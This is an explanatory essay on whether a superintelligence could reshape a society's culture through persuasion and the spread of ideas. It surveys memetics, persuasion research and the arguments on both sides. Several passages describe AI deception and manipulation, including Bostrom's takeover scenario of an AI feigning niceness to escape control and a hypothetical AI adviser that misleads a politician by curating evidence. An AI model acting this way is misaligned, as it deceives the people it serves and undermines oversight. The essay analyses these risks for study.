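# Could a superintelligence change culture and behaviour across a society by spreading ideas?

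## What it would mean to move a culture by spreading ideas

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. The question is whether one could change what a whole society believes, values and does without force, by persuading people and by introducing ideas that they pass on to others. This question draws on the experimental study of persuasion and the theory of cultural evolution.

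In *How Long Before Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted social skills among the fields in which a superintelligence would be much smarter than the best human brains. A superintelligence would therefore, by definition, be capable of superhuman persuasion, meaning that it would persuade more effectively than the best human persuaders under the same conditions. This does not mean the effect would be large, because the definition leaves open how much more persuasive a machine could be than the best preachers, salesmen and campaign strategists.

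Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether or not the means are fair. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they have not agreed on a definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, some as a form of trickery, and some as a form of pressure. Each account has trouble with ordinary cases. For instance, if manipulation is hidden influence, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the target will almost certainly notice them. A workable definition is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Even that leaves borderline cases, such as a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate rather than the equivalent 10% fatality rate because patients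 then agree more readily. Whether an influence is manipulative is also a separate question from whether it is strong.

"Culture" is used in two senses. Researchers on cultural evolution typically follow the biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who define it as information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from one another by teaching, imitation and other social learning. In this sense, culture is something individuals have. But people also speak of the culture of a group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) warns against confusing the two. It distinguishes knowing how to make a Cornish pasty from Cornish culture.

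### Memes, and the objection to them

In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) coined the word "meme" for a unit of cultural transmission. He argued that evolution by natural selection needs replicators, which are things that make copies of themselves with unequal success, but that these don't have to be genes, and that human culture had produced a new kind. His examples were tunes, ideas, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots or building arches, all of which pass from brain to brain by imitation. Successful memes would share the longevity, fecundity (the number of copies they give rise to) and copying-fidelity of successful genes. He proposed rough measures of success, such as citations for a scientific idea and shop sales for a style of shoe. He also noted that memes compete for attention, because a brain can do only a few things at once and an idea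 that occupies it displaces others. They compete for airtime and newspaper columns in the same way.

Dawkins admitted that he was "on shaky ground" with fidelity, because scientists change an idea when they pass it on. He had himself reworked the ideas he borrowed from the biologist Robert Trivers. He answered that the meme is whatever the versions have in common. Biologists all have different accounts of Darwin's theory in their heads, but everyone who understands the theory shares some essential part of it.

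In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argued that memetics offers as an explanation what itself needs explaining. When a story or recipe stays recognisable for centuries, memeticists infer that people must be copying it faithfully. But people who retell a story preserve some of what they heard and rebuild the rest to suit their own capacities and interests. These small changes ought to add up until the story is unrecognisable, but they don't. Sperber's *Cultural Attractors* (2011) attributes this to the changes tending to go in the same direction. He guessed that someone who had heard only a version of *Little Red Riding Hood* that ends with the wolf eating the girl would either not retell it or give it a happy ending. Dropping the tale is cultural selection, the process by which some ideas and practices are kept and copied while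 others die out. Changing the ending is what Sperber called attraction, and the version around which retellings cluster is a cultural attractor.

The anthropologist Scott Atran also argues in *The Trouble with Memes* that high-fidelity transmission of culture is the exception. Scott-Phillips (2017), in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*, ran one of Sperber's thought experiments as a real experiment to test copying against reconstruction, and concluded that ordinary transmission is reconstructive. If people do reconstruct ideas, then explaining why an idea is stable requires studying what makes ideas of that type easy to produce again, rather than how well people copy them.

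Critics also objected that a gene copy has one parent, whereas a person may come to believe in God through a single evangelist, two parents or a whole neighbourhood. Beliefs also depend on other beliefs, which makes it hard to say where one meme ends and another begins. Memetics did not recover as a science. Its journal published 41 original studies in eight years and closed for lack of good submissions. In *Why Did Memetics Fail*, Chvaja (2020) blames memeticists' preoccupation with what memes are and where they are located. Their rivals in gene-culture coevolution theory, who did not need discrete units, meanwhile built models and tested hypotheses.

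A fair amount of the concept still holds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett requires only that a "way" of doing or making something recur with enough resemblance, however that resemblance comes about. Both camps now accept in principle that selection and attraction each play a part, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they disagree about how much each matters. *Cultural Selection* (Lewens 2024) builds explanations from both. Sperber himself accepts that printing and internet forwarding make exact copies, so a post can reach a million people unchanged. Those readers may still interpret it differently, as with Sperber's own example of the word "meme", which people often repeat while meaning rather different things by it.

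A person or machine that designs an idea and releases it seems to control the wording but not the version people end up with. An idea already near an attractor, a version people tend to converge on, should stay much the same as it spreads. One far from any attractor will probably drift or disappear, unless the designer can also change the habits and surroundings that produce attractors. In this weaker sense, a meme is a unit of culture, such as a belief, phrase or practice, that people adopt from one another in recognisable form. Memetic propagation happens when the people or AIs who adopt an idea spread it beyond those its author reached directly.

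### The chain from reach to transmission

Students of advertising and persuasion have long broken the process into stages. Barry, in *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects*, describes a running quarrel between those who say advertising works only when it sells and those who see a series of steps between not knowing of a product and buying it. The psychologist William McGuire distinguished twelve steps, as The Communication Initiative recounts, beginning with exposure to the message and attention to it. For memes, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, in *What makes a meme successful*, used four: a person assimilates the idea, retains it, expresses it, and the expression reaches someone else. He wrote the fitness of a meme, roughly the number of copies in one generation for each copy in the last, as a product:

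F = A × R × E × T

A is the share of encounters that end in assimilation, and R is the share of assimilated ideas that people remember, so neither can exceed one. E is the number of times a host expresses the idea, and T is the number of copies of each expression that reach potential new hosts, so both can exceed one. The four factors are multiplied together, so if any of them is zero, the product is zero.

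An attempt to move a culture involves slightly more steps. It must reach people, hold their attention, change a belief, make the change last, turn it into action, and get people to pass it on. The table shows these steps for an invented campaign in an invented country of ten million adults. The right-hand column shows the same campaign run by a perfect persuader, who convinces everyone who pays attention but is no better at the other steps.

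| Link | Share who get through | People left | People left with perfect persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 80% | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Pay attention | 25% | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Change their belief | 10% (perfect: 100%) | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Still hold it months later | 30% | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| Act on it | 20% | 12,000 | 120,000 |

Perfect persuasion multiplies the result by ten, but still only 1.2% of the country acts. If persuasion stays at 10% and every other link is perfect, a million people act. That is the maximum without better persuasion, because a product of shares can't exceed its smallest factor. Claims about superhuman persuasion usually concern the middle row, persuasion itself. Whether they carry over to a society depends on whether the same system could also improve the other rows.

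Passing on differs from the other links because it is measured by the average number of new adopters each adopter brings in, which can exceed one, rather than by a share. If each of the 12,000 brings in half a new adopter on average, later rounds add 6,000, then 3,000, and the total levels off near 24,000. If each brings in more than one, the number of adopters keeps growing until too few people are left to win over. Propagation matters so much to the argument because it is the only link that could make up for losses at all the others.

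The links are not independent, although the arithmetic treats them as if they were. Heylighen points out that informal wording may make an idea easier to take in but also lead people to take in a different idea from the one expressed. Belief also does not have to come before action. The market researcher Herbert Krugman (1965) suggested that advertising can work on people who are barely involved in the message, by changing which of their existing attitudes is most prominent when they look at the product. A persuader could use this method without having to win an argument.

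### How researchers measure an effect

Krugman recalled that after the First World War, people assumed that anyone exposed to a message was persuaded by it. By 1965, researchers thought the mass media had limited power. Telling whether a message persuaded people or only reached them requires a control group. Researchers randomly assign people to see the message or not, then ask both groups the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups' average answers that is larger than chance would produce is the effect of the message.

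Researchers report that difference in one of two units. The first is the percentage point. If support for a policy averages 50 on a 0–100 scale in the control group and 53 in the treated group, the effect is three percentage points. Researchers also use this unit for shares, as when 53% of a group sign a petition instead of 50%, and the two uses are easily confused. A three-point rise on a scale may mean that everyone moved by three points, or that one person in ten moved by thirty and nobody else moved. The second unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a three-point effect is 0.12 standard deviations, and if answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person would be at about the 55th percentile of the untreated group. Standard deviations let researchers compare studies that used different scales, but they don't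 show whether an effect matters.

What people say also differs from what they do. An attitude is an evaluation of something, such as a policy, a candidate or a neighbour, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people. *The Psychology of Attitudes and Persuasion* (2021) reports that indirect measures, which are designed to capture automatic evaluations, often disagree with the answers people give and predict different outcomes. Behaviour, such as a vote, a purchase or a donation, is distinct from both the stated and the automatic evaluation. A questionnaire filled in straight after a message tests the change of belief but not the later links in the chain. A control group can even hide the spread of an idea, because the gap between the groups narrows if treated people talk to untreated ones and convince them.

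Small effects can still have large consequences when the outcome depends on a threshold, as it does in an election. If the ten million adults of the invented country voted and split 5,040,000 to 4,960,000, the ordinary campaign's 12,000 converts could not reverse the result. The perfect persuader's 120,000 could, if all of them would otherwise have backed the winner. The government would change, and perhaps the laws too, even though almost 99 voters in 100 had voted as they would have anyway. Most of culture has no such threshold, so moving the average by one point does not transform how people raise children, what they find shameful or whom they trust.

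### Persuading a person, moving an average, changing a norm

People tend to use "mass persuasion" for three claims of increasing strength, and evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the next. The weakest is that a system can persuade an individual, in a conversation, of something that person did not believe before. A stronger claim is that it can shift the average opinion of a population, which requires reach and attention on a scale that no laboratory study provides. The strongest is that it can change norms so that people keep to the new practice, and expect it of one another, after the campaign has stopped.

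A norm can sustain itself because many people adopt whatever is most common around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mathematical model by the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd in which an exaggerated form of this tendency keeps a common belief common even though individuals learn it badly. The same tendency would gradually undo a small shift produced by a campaign. It would also protect a new norm once most people had adopted it, so reaching a majority would be harder than keeping one.

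Practices also support one another. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) gives the example of Sweden, where people drove on the left until 1967 in cars that also had the steering wheel on the left, because most were imported. Drivers could not see well enough to overtake safely, and Jansson suggests that this problem helped bring about the switch to driving on the right. No one could have made the switch by persuading drivers one at a time, because having only some of them change sides would have been much more dangerous than having none do so. Once everyone drove on the right, each driver had good reason to continue, whatever they thought of the reform. A norm may therefore survive even when individuals are persuaded to oppose it, or change when very few have been.

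There are three main positions on whether a superintelligence could bring about this last kind of change. The first is that it could, because it would surpass humans at persuasion and at designing ideas that spread, and could work on a whole population at once. The second is that persuasion has low limits at any level of intelligence, so even a superintelligence would soon meet the same resistance as human campaigns. The third is that culture may shift without any campaign, as people come to depend on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and recommender systems (software that chooses and orders what each user sees in a feed). In Jansson's account, these systems already filter and recombine the culture that produced them.

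## The view that a superintelligence could do it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that he thinks would be particularly useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. The others are amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, the AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wanted. An AI that lacked social skills could build them for itself if it was good at AI research. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI that has improved itself in this way makes a long-term plan and pretends to be nice until it is ready to act openly.

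Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI could be more persuasive than the best human campaigner in every conversation and still not meet this definition, because it would also have to outdo all the world's parties, churches, advertisers and parents put together. But Bostrom's AI needs only enough people to cooperate for long enough, and those might be a few engineers and officials. Further premises are needed to show that it could change the norms of a whole society.

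His chapter begins by claiming that humans dominate other animals because of a slight expansion in their mental abilities. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no such gain in power. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. One commenter on the reading guide argued that if humans became powerful by getting better at passing on what they knew, a further improvement in transmitting culture might be very powerful too. Even if that is true, a species that accumulates knowledge over generations differs from a single agent that chooses what everyone else will pass on.

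In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to very strange outcomes. He didn't say what those outcomes would be, as Fox News (2023) noted, and his post gave no reason for expecting persuasion to come first. Two years later, The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) judged that events had proved him right. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts that AI now beats expert persuaders in experiments but finds no evidence of a comparable effect outside them. If Altman was right about the order, the ability doesn't depend on superintelligence, and researchers can test much of the case on existing systems.

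Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity as easily as chess programs defeat the best human players. In a TED talk quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Yudkowsky applied this idea to persuasion. Nobody understands exactly how the brain works, he said, "so it's a great place to exploit". He compared our position to that of eleventh-century craftsmen who receive the design for an air conditioner. They might build it, but the cold air would surprise them because they don't know how pressure and temperature are related. Similarly, people could not foresee a method of persuasion that relied on facts about the brain they hadn't discovered.

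This is a good reason not to treat a failure of imagination as proof that no method exists, but it is only weak evidence that one does. The air conditioner works by using a law of nature, and it is disputed whether words alone can use anything similar in the brain. The comparison with chess is also imperfect, because both players start with the same pieces. *Levels of superpersuasion*, an essay that grades how persuasive an AI might become, points out that a far superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. An AI that can only send text may be similarly limited. Supporters sometimes cite Yudkowsky's AI-box role-plays, in which he played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement, but the other players knew that they were talking to Yudkowsky. Lawfare's review of the book lists whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed among three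 questions that the book leaves open.

### Headroom and combined talents

The view does not require mind control. *Levels of superpersuasion* runs from an AI that persuades less well than a reasonably good salesman up to one that can make a person do anything the body is capable of. Its author would be surprised by anything beyond an AI that matches the most persuasive people in history and does so with a great many people at once, adjusting its approach to each. That would be more than enough to matter to a society. The simplest argument for getting that far, or a little further, starts from the differences between people:

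1. People differ widely in how well they persuade.
2. Even the best persuaders had one lifetime in which to practise, and ordinary human memory and attention.
3. When people differ widely in a skill and practice improves it, the best person so far has probably not reached the maximum.
4. Therefore, a system without those limits could persuade better than any human has.

All of these premises concern skill. The third is too strong as it stands. People differ widely in spelling, yet the best spellers already get nearly every word right, so a superintelligence could hardly improve on them. The argument works only if persuasion is more like chess, in which computers far outplay the best people. Evolution may also have already brought people some of the way to the limit of persuasive skill, because those who could win others over probably gained allies and mates by it, which is less true of those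 who could prove theorems.

The first premise relies on famous cases that are hard to interpret. *Levels of superpersuasion* suggests that Rasputin owed his influence largely to the Tsar and Tsarina's belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son, and that Steve Jobs's salesmanship had no large effects outside computers and phones. If circumstances explain these people's success, the range of human success exaggerates the range of human skill. Defenders can reply that an AI could wait for the right circumstances. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity, and a system that backed many would-be leaders at once would need less luck than any one of them. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on patience and many attempts rather than on persuasive skill beyond the human range.

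A second argument relies only on persuasive techniques that humans already have. Some people respond to preachers, some to salesmen and some to a patient friend. A system that had learned all their methods, and could tell which to use, would persuade everyone whom at least one of them could have persuaded. Altman repeated a version of this in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Someone had once told him never to believe that propaganda doesn't work on him, because "they just haven't found the right thing for you yet". His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade.

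How much a system gains by combining the talents of several persuaders depends on the overlap between the people each can win over. Suppose each of ten persuaders can win over 10% of an audience. If each wins a different tenth, the combined system wins everybody. If their successes are independent, it wins about 65%. If all ten win the same easily persuaded tenth, it still wins only 10%.

The limited evidence suggests a fair amount of overlap. *Levels of superpersuasion* notes that advertisers, social movements and religions already adapt their appeals to different groups, and suggests that going beyond about a hundred profiles would probably add little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) concluded that the persuasive power of near-future AI would probably come less from personalisation or larger models than from training and prompting that get a model to use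 more information. Persuasion also sometimes depends on a relationship rather than a skill that a system could learn. For example, a mother can get her son to send flowers on Mother's Day because she is his mother. The human experts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and the paper warns that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

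### Parallel conversations and simulated audiences

A canvasser who talked to twenty people a day, 250 days a year, for forty years would have 200,000 conversations. A system that could hold a million conversations at once would have five times as many in its first round. It would also learn more from them. If a canvasser tries two opening lines on a hundred people each and about half of them agree, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between the lines. With half a million people for each line, that margin falls to about 0.2 points. The system could therefore find hundreds of improvements too small for any human to notice, and use them all in its next million conversations.

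The argument's premises concern scale, but they also assume that the system can reach people and observe the results. A chatbot can record that someone agreed with it, but it usually cannot see whether that person still agrees months later or what they told others. A system that learns from quick agreement may therefore become very good at getting people to agree and end the conversation. Separate copies would also have to share what they learn. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, concedes that mass persuasion is harder without a common memory, though it suggests that copies could coordinate through shared documents.

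Simulation would avoid some of these problems. If a system had a good enough model of its audience, it could try out ten thousand messages in private and send only the best, so that nobody outside would see the failures. The argument can be put like this:

1. A superintelligence could predict how people would respond to a message.
2. It could test far more messages on simulated people than anyone could test on real ones.
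3. The message that does best in simulation will also do unusually well in reality.
4. Therefore, it could find messages that no human campaign would have found.

Critics mostly dispute the first premise. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that there are limits to what any intelligence can predict, including the behaviour of the human brain. *Levels of superpersuasion* offers several possible reasons. Behaviour may be chaotic, like weather, simulating a brain may take too much computation, or a conversation may reveal too little about the brain behind it. Similarly, two computers can show exactly the same picture while one runs Linux and the other Windows, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other.

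These objections are strong against anyone who claims that an AI could script a person's actions. They matter less to a campaign, which needs to know only which of two leaflets will do better on average. For a campaign, the third premise is the weaker one. Any simulation has errors, and a search through ten thousand messages will tend to favour those whose effect the simulation overestimates. This gets worse the more thoroughly the system searches, unless it tests the winners on real people. So simulation reduces the need for access to them but doesn't remove it. A model of how individuals react also leaves out what they will say to one another afterwards, and the spread of an idea depends on those conversations.

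### Friendship, money and human allies

The arguments so far are only about persuasion through conversation. Defenders of the view say a superintelligence could also use pictures and voices, keep people company for years, pay them, and recruit others to speak for it. Much human persuasion is an exchange, in which an employer offers money and status or a friend offers affection. *Levels of superpersuasion* notes that intelligence alone supplies none of these, but that an AI might earn them by running a company or a government much better than people can.

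Money and human allies would let an AI do more, but relying on them somewhat weakens the claim about persuasion. An official who takes a bribe from an AI acts mainly for the money, and may not change any beliefs. Human allies support the argument better, because they have reputations, relationships and platforms that an AI would otherwise lack. If an AI won over a president or the head of a large technology company, it would not have to persuade the public one by one. But it would first have to win over that person, whose advisers and rivals would have reasons to interfere.

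*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes probably the most plausible case of this type. It imagines the AI as a trusted adviser rather than a salesman. A busy politician has an AI whose advice has nearly always been good. When she ignored it about an infrastructure bill, her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells her that a longtime aide is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed the aide's absences, a think-tank report shows that the aide's advice has been poor, and constituents send angry emails. All of this traces back to the same AI in some way. When she asks for evidence against the claim, the AI shows her the weakest evidence.

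The essay claims only that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", and says it could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The AI adviser would need to be right about things that people can check, so that they trust it on things they can't, and to choose which facts they see. It would need little eloquence. People who refused to rely on it would work more slowly and lose out to those who did. The weak point is that trust depends on the adviser's record. Each falsehood that people discover reduces that trust, so the adviser can mislead them only rarely or where nobody will find out. Rival AIs might expose it, although the essay suggests that they might not always be willing or able to. The scenario also assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive people and that the government has taken no precautions.

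### Why a slight advantage might be enough

Some defenders argue that extraordinary skill isn't necessary. A system only slightly better than the best human persuaders could still have a very large effect, on their view, if it were cheap enough to use on everyone, never got tired, and pushed everyone in the same direction. Holden Karnofsky goes further in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a broader argument about conflict, which says that even human-level AI could prevail by rivalling humanity in total population and resources.

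The invented campaign in the country of ten million adults shows how this might work. It persuaded 10% of those who paid attention, and 12,000 people ended up acting. Raising the 10% to 12% brings the total to 14,400. If the system can also afford to approach everyone again, in conversation rather than by leaflet, and this doubles both the share who pay attention and the share who still hold the belief months later, the total rises to 57,600, nearly five times the original figure. Greater persuasiveness raises the total by only a fifth, while the repeated conversations, which are possible because they cost so little, quadruple it.

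The doubling is an assumption, however. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversation persuades significantly more than a static message, at least immediately, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. It also warns that persuasive skill does not bring unlimited reach, because platforms can demand proof of identity and may demand more of it as AI improves. People might learn to dismiss messages they recognise as AI-generated, but the same paper calls the evidence for this weak, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

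Competition is a more serious difficulty. If one party can deploy a million AI canvassers, so can the other, and much of their work may cancel out. The thesis therefore holds only if one side has the technology first or has far more of it, or if many AIs push the same way. This is similar to Bostrom's requirement that the persuader outweigh everyone else combined. The requirement would be easier to meet on matters that nobody cares enough to contest.

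### What would count against the view

Few people who hold this view have said in advance what would change their minds, but their replies to critics give some idea. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* responds to the objections that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to influence them, that people resist beliefs they have an incentive to reject, and that someone will catch the AI's lies. The paper argues that all three are mostly wrong, but good evidence for any of them would weaken its case.

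| Argument | What it depends on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom | Skill | More capable models stop out-persuading weaker ones |
| Combined talents | Skill, and enough information to match the method to the person | The same people yield to every persuader and the rest yield to none |
| Parallel conversations | Scale, and access to people and results | More conversations stop producing better methods |
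| Simulated audiences | Accurate simulation | Messages that win in simulation do no better than others with real people |
| Trusted adviser | Access, and competence at other work | People stop relying on an AI soon after it misleads them |
| Slight advantage | Scale and access | Repetition wears off, or rival campaigns cancel it |

Researchers could look for most of these results now, with existing models. Yudkowsky's argument from undiscovered facts about the brain is much harder to test, because an AI that fails to find a way to influence people using such facts may not be intelligent enough. Evidence against the argument would have to come from brain research showing a limit on how far anyone could predict or steer a person through words, sounds and images.

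## The view that persuasion has low limits at any level of intelligence

Sceptics argue that any persuader, however clever, is limited by its audience, because people check what they hear, have little attention to spare and also hear from rival persuaders. If these facts set the limit on persuasion, the best human campaigners may already be close to it, and a superintelligence would not get much further.

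### Open vigilance

The psychological part of the case goes back to *Epistemic Vigilance*, by Sperber, Clément and colleagues. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to error and deceit. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by lying, and listeners would eventually do better to ignore them. People still listen to one another, so they presumably have some way of filtering what they hear. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who worked on the paper, calls this filter "open vigilance" because it lets in most useful messages and keeps out most harmful ones.

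According to *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017), experiments show that people are good at filtering claims. They compare a claim with what they already believe, ask whether its source is competent and means them well, and weigh the reasons given for it. Suppose someone gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, and thinks the speaker is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Hearing the claim raises her odds to 3 to 99, or about 3%. To bring her to even odds, the speaker would have to be 99 times as likely to make the claim if it is true. Nobody reasons quite like this, but the calculation explains why eloquence alone does so little to help a stranger persuade people.

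Mercier sees the same limits in the history of propaganda. Medieval priests despaired of peasants who resisted Christian precepts, and on his account Nazi propaganda couldn't even get Germans to like the Nazis. He thinks people reject true claims, such as that vaccines are safe, more often than they accept false ones. Some false beliefs spread because they are intuitive, such as the belief that the earth is flat. People profess others to impress, annoy or please someone, but don't act as if they were true.

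This last explanation is less reassuring than it looks, because norms depend partly on what people expect of one another. People can still follow a belief that hardly anybody holds if everybody professes it. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, counts changing what people think others believe as a type of persuasion, and gives the example of convincing each general that all the other generals support a coup. A general who checks that claim carefully may still act on it, because the other generals are more likely to support the coup if they believe the claim too.

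Critics also doubt that the filter is so reliable. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people have exaggerated human gullibility, but not that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. Arguing for the theory substantially raised belief and arguing against it lowered belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants also trusted AI more after it had argued for the theory than after it had argued against it.

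A defender of Mercier can fairly reply that people who were unsure had no firm belief to check the claim against, but they should still have been able to check the reasons. People can't look up every figure during a conversation, and they seem to have accepted inaccurate reasons that sounded good, since telling the model to use only accurate information dramatically reduced its power to promote conspiracies. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports a similar pattern in political conversations, where the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

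Believers in superhuman persuasion have a stronger reply, which accepts the theory. Vigilant people still accept good reasons and believe sources that have earned their trust, and a superintelligence would have more good reasons and more earned trust than any human. In the calculation above, an adviser with a good enough record could bring the doubter to even odds just by stating the claim. But such trust is easily lost, and Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that people will trust the models less if made-up facts contaminate them. On this reading, vigilance restricts which changes a superintelligence could bring about more than how large they could be. Moving a society towards something true or useful would be much easier than moving it towards something that harms the people who adopt it.

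### What campaigns achieve in American elections

The best-known field evidence for low limits is Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). They pooled 40 existing field experiments on letters, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine studies of their own, seven of them randomised. Their best guess from the existing experiments was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800. They thought the evidence could support an estimate of one in 175 at most.

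Their own studies tested doorstep conversations, which earlier research on turnout had suggested would work best. The canvassing organisation Working America first enrolled voters in an online survey with dozens of questions on different subjects, to make them less likely to connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then gave a political message to some of the people who answered the door and a placebo to the others, and the organisation surveyed both groups again. In the randomised experiments with outcomes measured in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Combining old and new studies of personal contact gave an effect of 0.58 percentage points on support for the candidate (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66).

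The canvassers were capable of persuading voters. In a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points. In the 2016 Ohio Senate race it gained 5.9 points in late summer, but the gain had vanished by election day, and the same programme had no effect when canvassers repeated it closer to the vote. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters in a general election learn what they want to know from the party label on the ballot, and that by autumn the media have already given them every argument they care to remember. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot-measure votes, where there are no such labels.

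This explanation somewhat limits what the result can show about culture. Most beliefs about child-rearing, food or manners aren't tied to anything like a political party, so a primary may be the better comparison. Some are tied to a religion or a family tradition, and those might be as hard to change as a vote for president.

The limits may also reflect the campaigners' methods. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman's brief for practitioners, describes how Working America used early experiments to find which voters responded, and then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. In their longer article, Kalla and Broockman caution that the few positive results near election day could be flukes, and that the method behind the Working America result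 needs stronger assumptions than a randomised trial. Still, a system holding a million conversations at once would be good at running experiments to find out who responds to what. Kalla and Broockman also say that better messages remain possible, and that their experiments mostly measured one contact rather than a whole campaign, so many effects too small to detect might add up.

### Attention as the bottleneck

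The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can out-argue people but denies that this settles much. He writes that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides some of the strongest evidence for AI's skill, but it includes the caveat that existing attitudes and limited attention have always constrained lasting changes of opinion, and that AI does not obviously remove either constraint.

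The cost of reaching people limits how much a language model can save on persuasion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, against $100 by traditional methods. Generating the argument costs very little, but the campaign still has to pay to reach voters, so it saves only between a quarter and about half. A more intelligent model would not make postage, advertising space or phone lists any cheaper.

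Tadepalli describes experiments as "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. A canvasser, by contrast, first has to get people to listen. Tadepalli also finds no sign of effective AI persuasion in the 2026 midterm elections.

Believers in strong AI persuasion can answer that an AI assistant doesn't need to seek people out, because they open it themselves for help with other things. But someone who wants help with a spreadsheet is not necessarily attending to tax policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla 2026) found that eight weeks of covert argument by an everyday chatbot moved opinions only about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation. Simon claims only that such bottlenecks will hold for the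 foreseeable future. To extend his conclusion to a superintelligence, sceptics need to show that greater intelligence would not help much in overcoming them.

### Why skill might not follow from intelligence

One argument for this view is that feedback on persuasion can be slow. A program that plays chess or writes code can find out within seconds whether it has succeeded, and can try again millions of times. A persuader may have to wait months to learn whether a change of mind lasted. If every follow-up takes six months, twenty improvements that each build on the last take ten years. More copies of the system would allow more comparisons at once but wouldn't shorten the wait. Reading everything people have written may teach a model to predict what they will say, but that is different from knowing how to change what they say.

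The obvious reply is that AI companies already have an enormous number of conversations to learn from, and in some of them users say they have changed their minds. A model could also practise on other models, or need fewer trials because it understands people better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that training increased persuasiveness more than model size did, which fits the sceptics' view that persuasive skill does not simply come with general ability. But the training worked even though its feedback came from short conversations. Nobody has shown that such training also makes a model better at changing the opinions people hold a year later.

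Poor feedback also makes the skill hard to measure. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o on arguments like those on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Contractors who rated the model's arguments placed them at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich ran the model covertly on the forum, it reached the 98th. Linch takes this as a sign that experiments underestimate what models can do. But the two results are not directly comparable, because the covert accounts lied about who they were, in one case posing as a trauma counsellor, and the forum's readers had asked for someone to argue with them.

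A deeper objection is that persuasion, unlike mathematics, has to overcome evolved resistance. On Mercier's view, people evolved to be difficult to exploit. For as long as humans have talked, those who were too easily led have suffered for it, and their descendants have inherited defences against many tricks. Success at mathematics is therefore weak evidence of success at persuasion.

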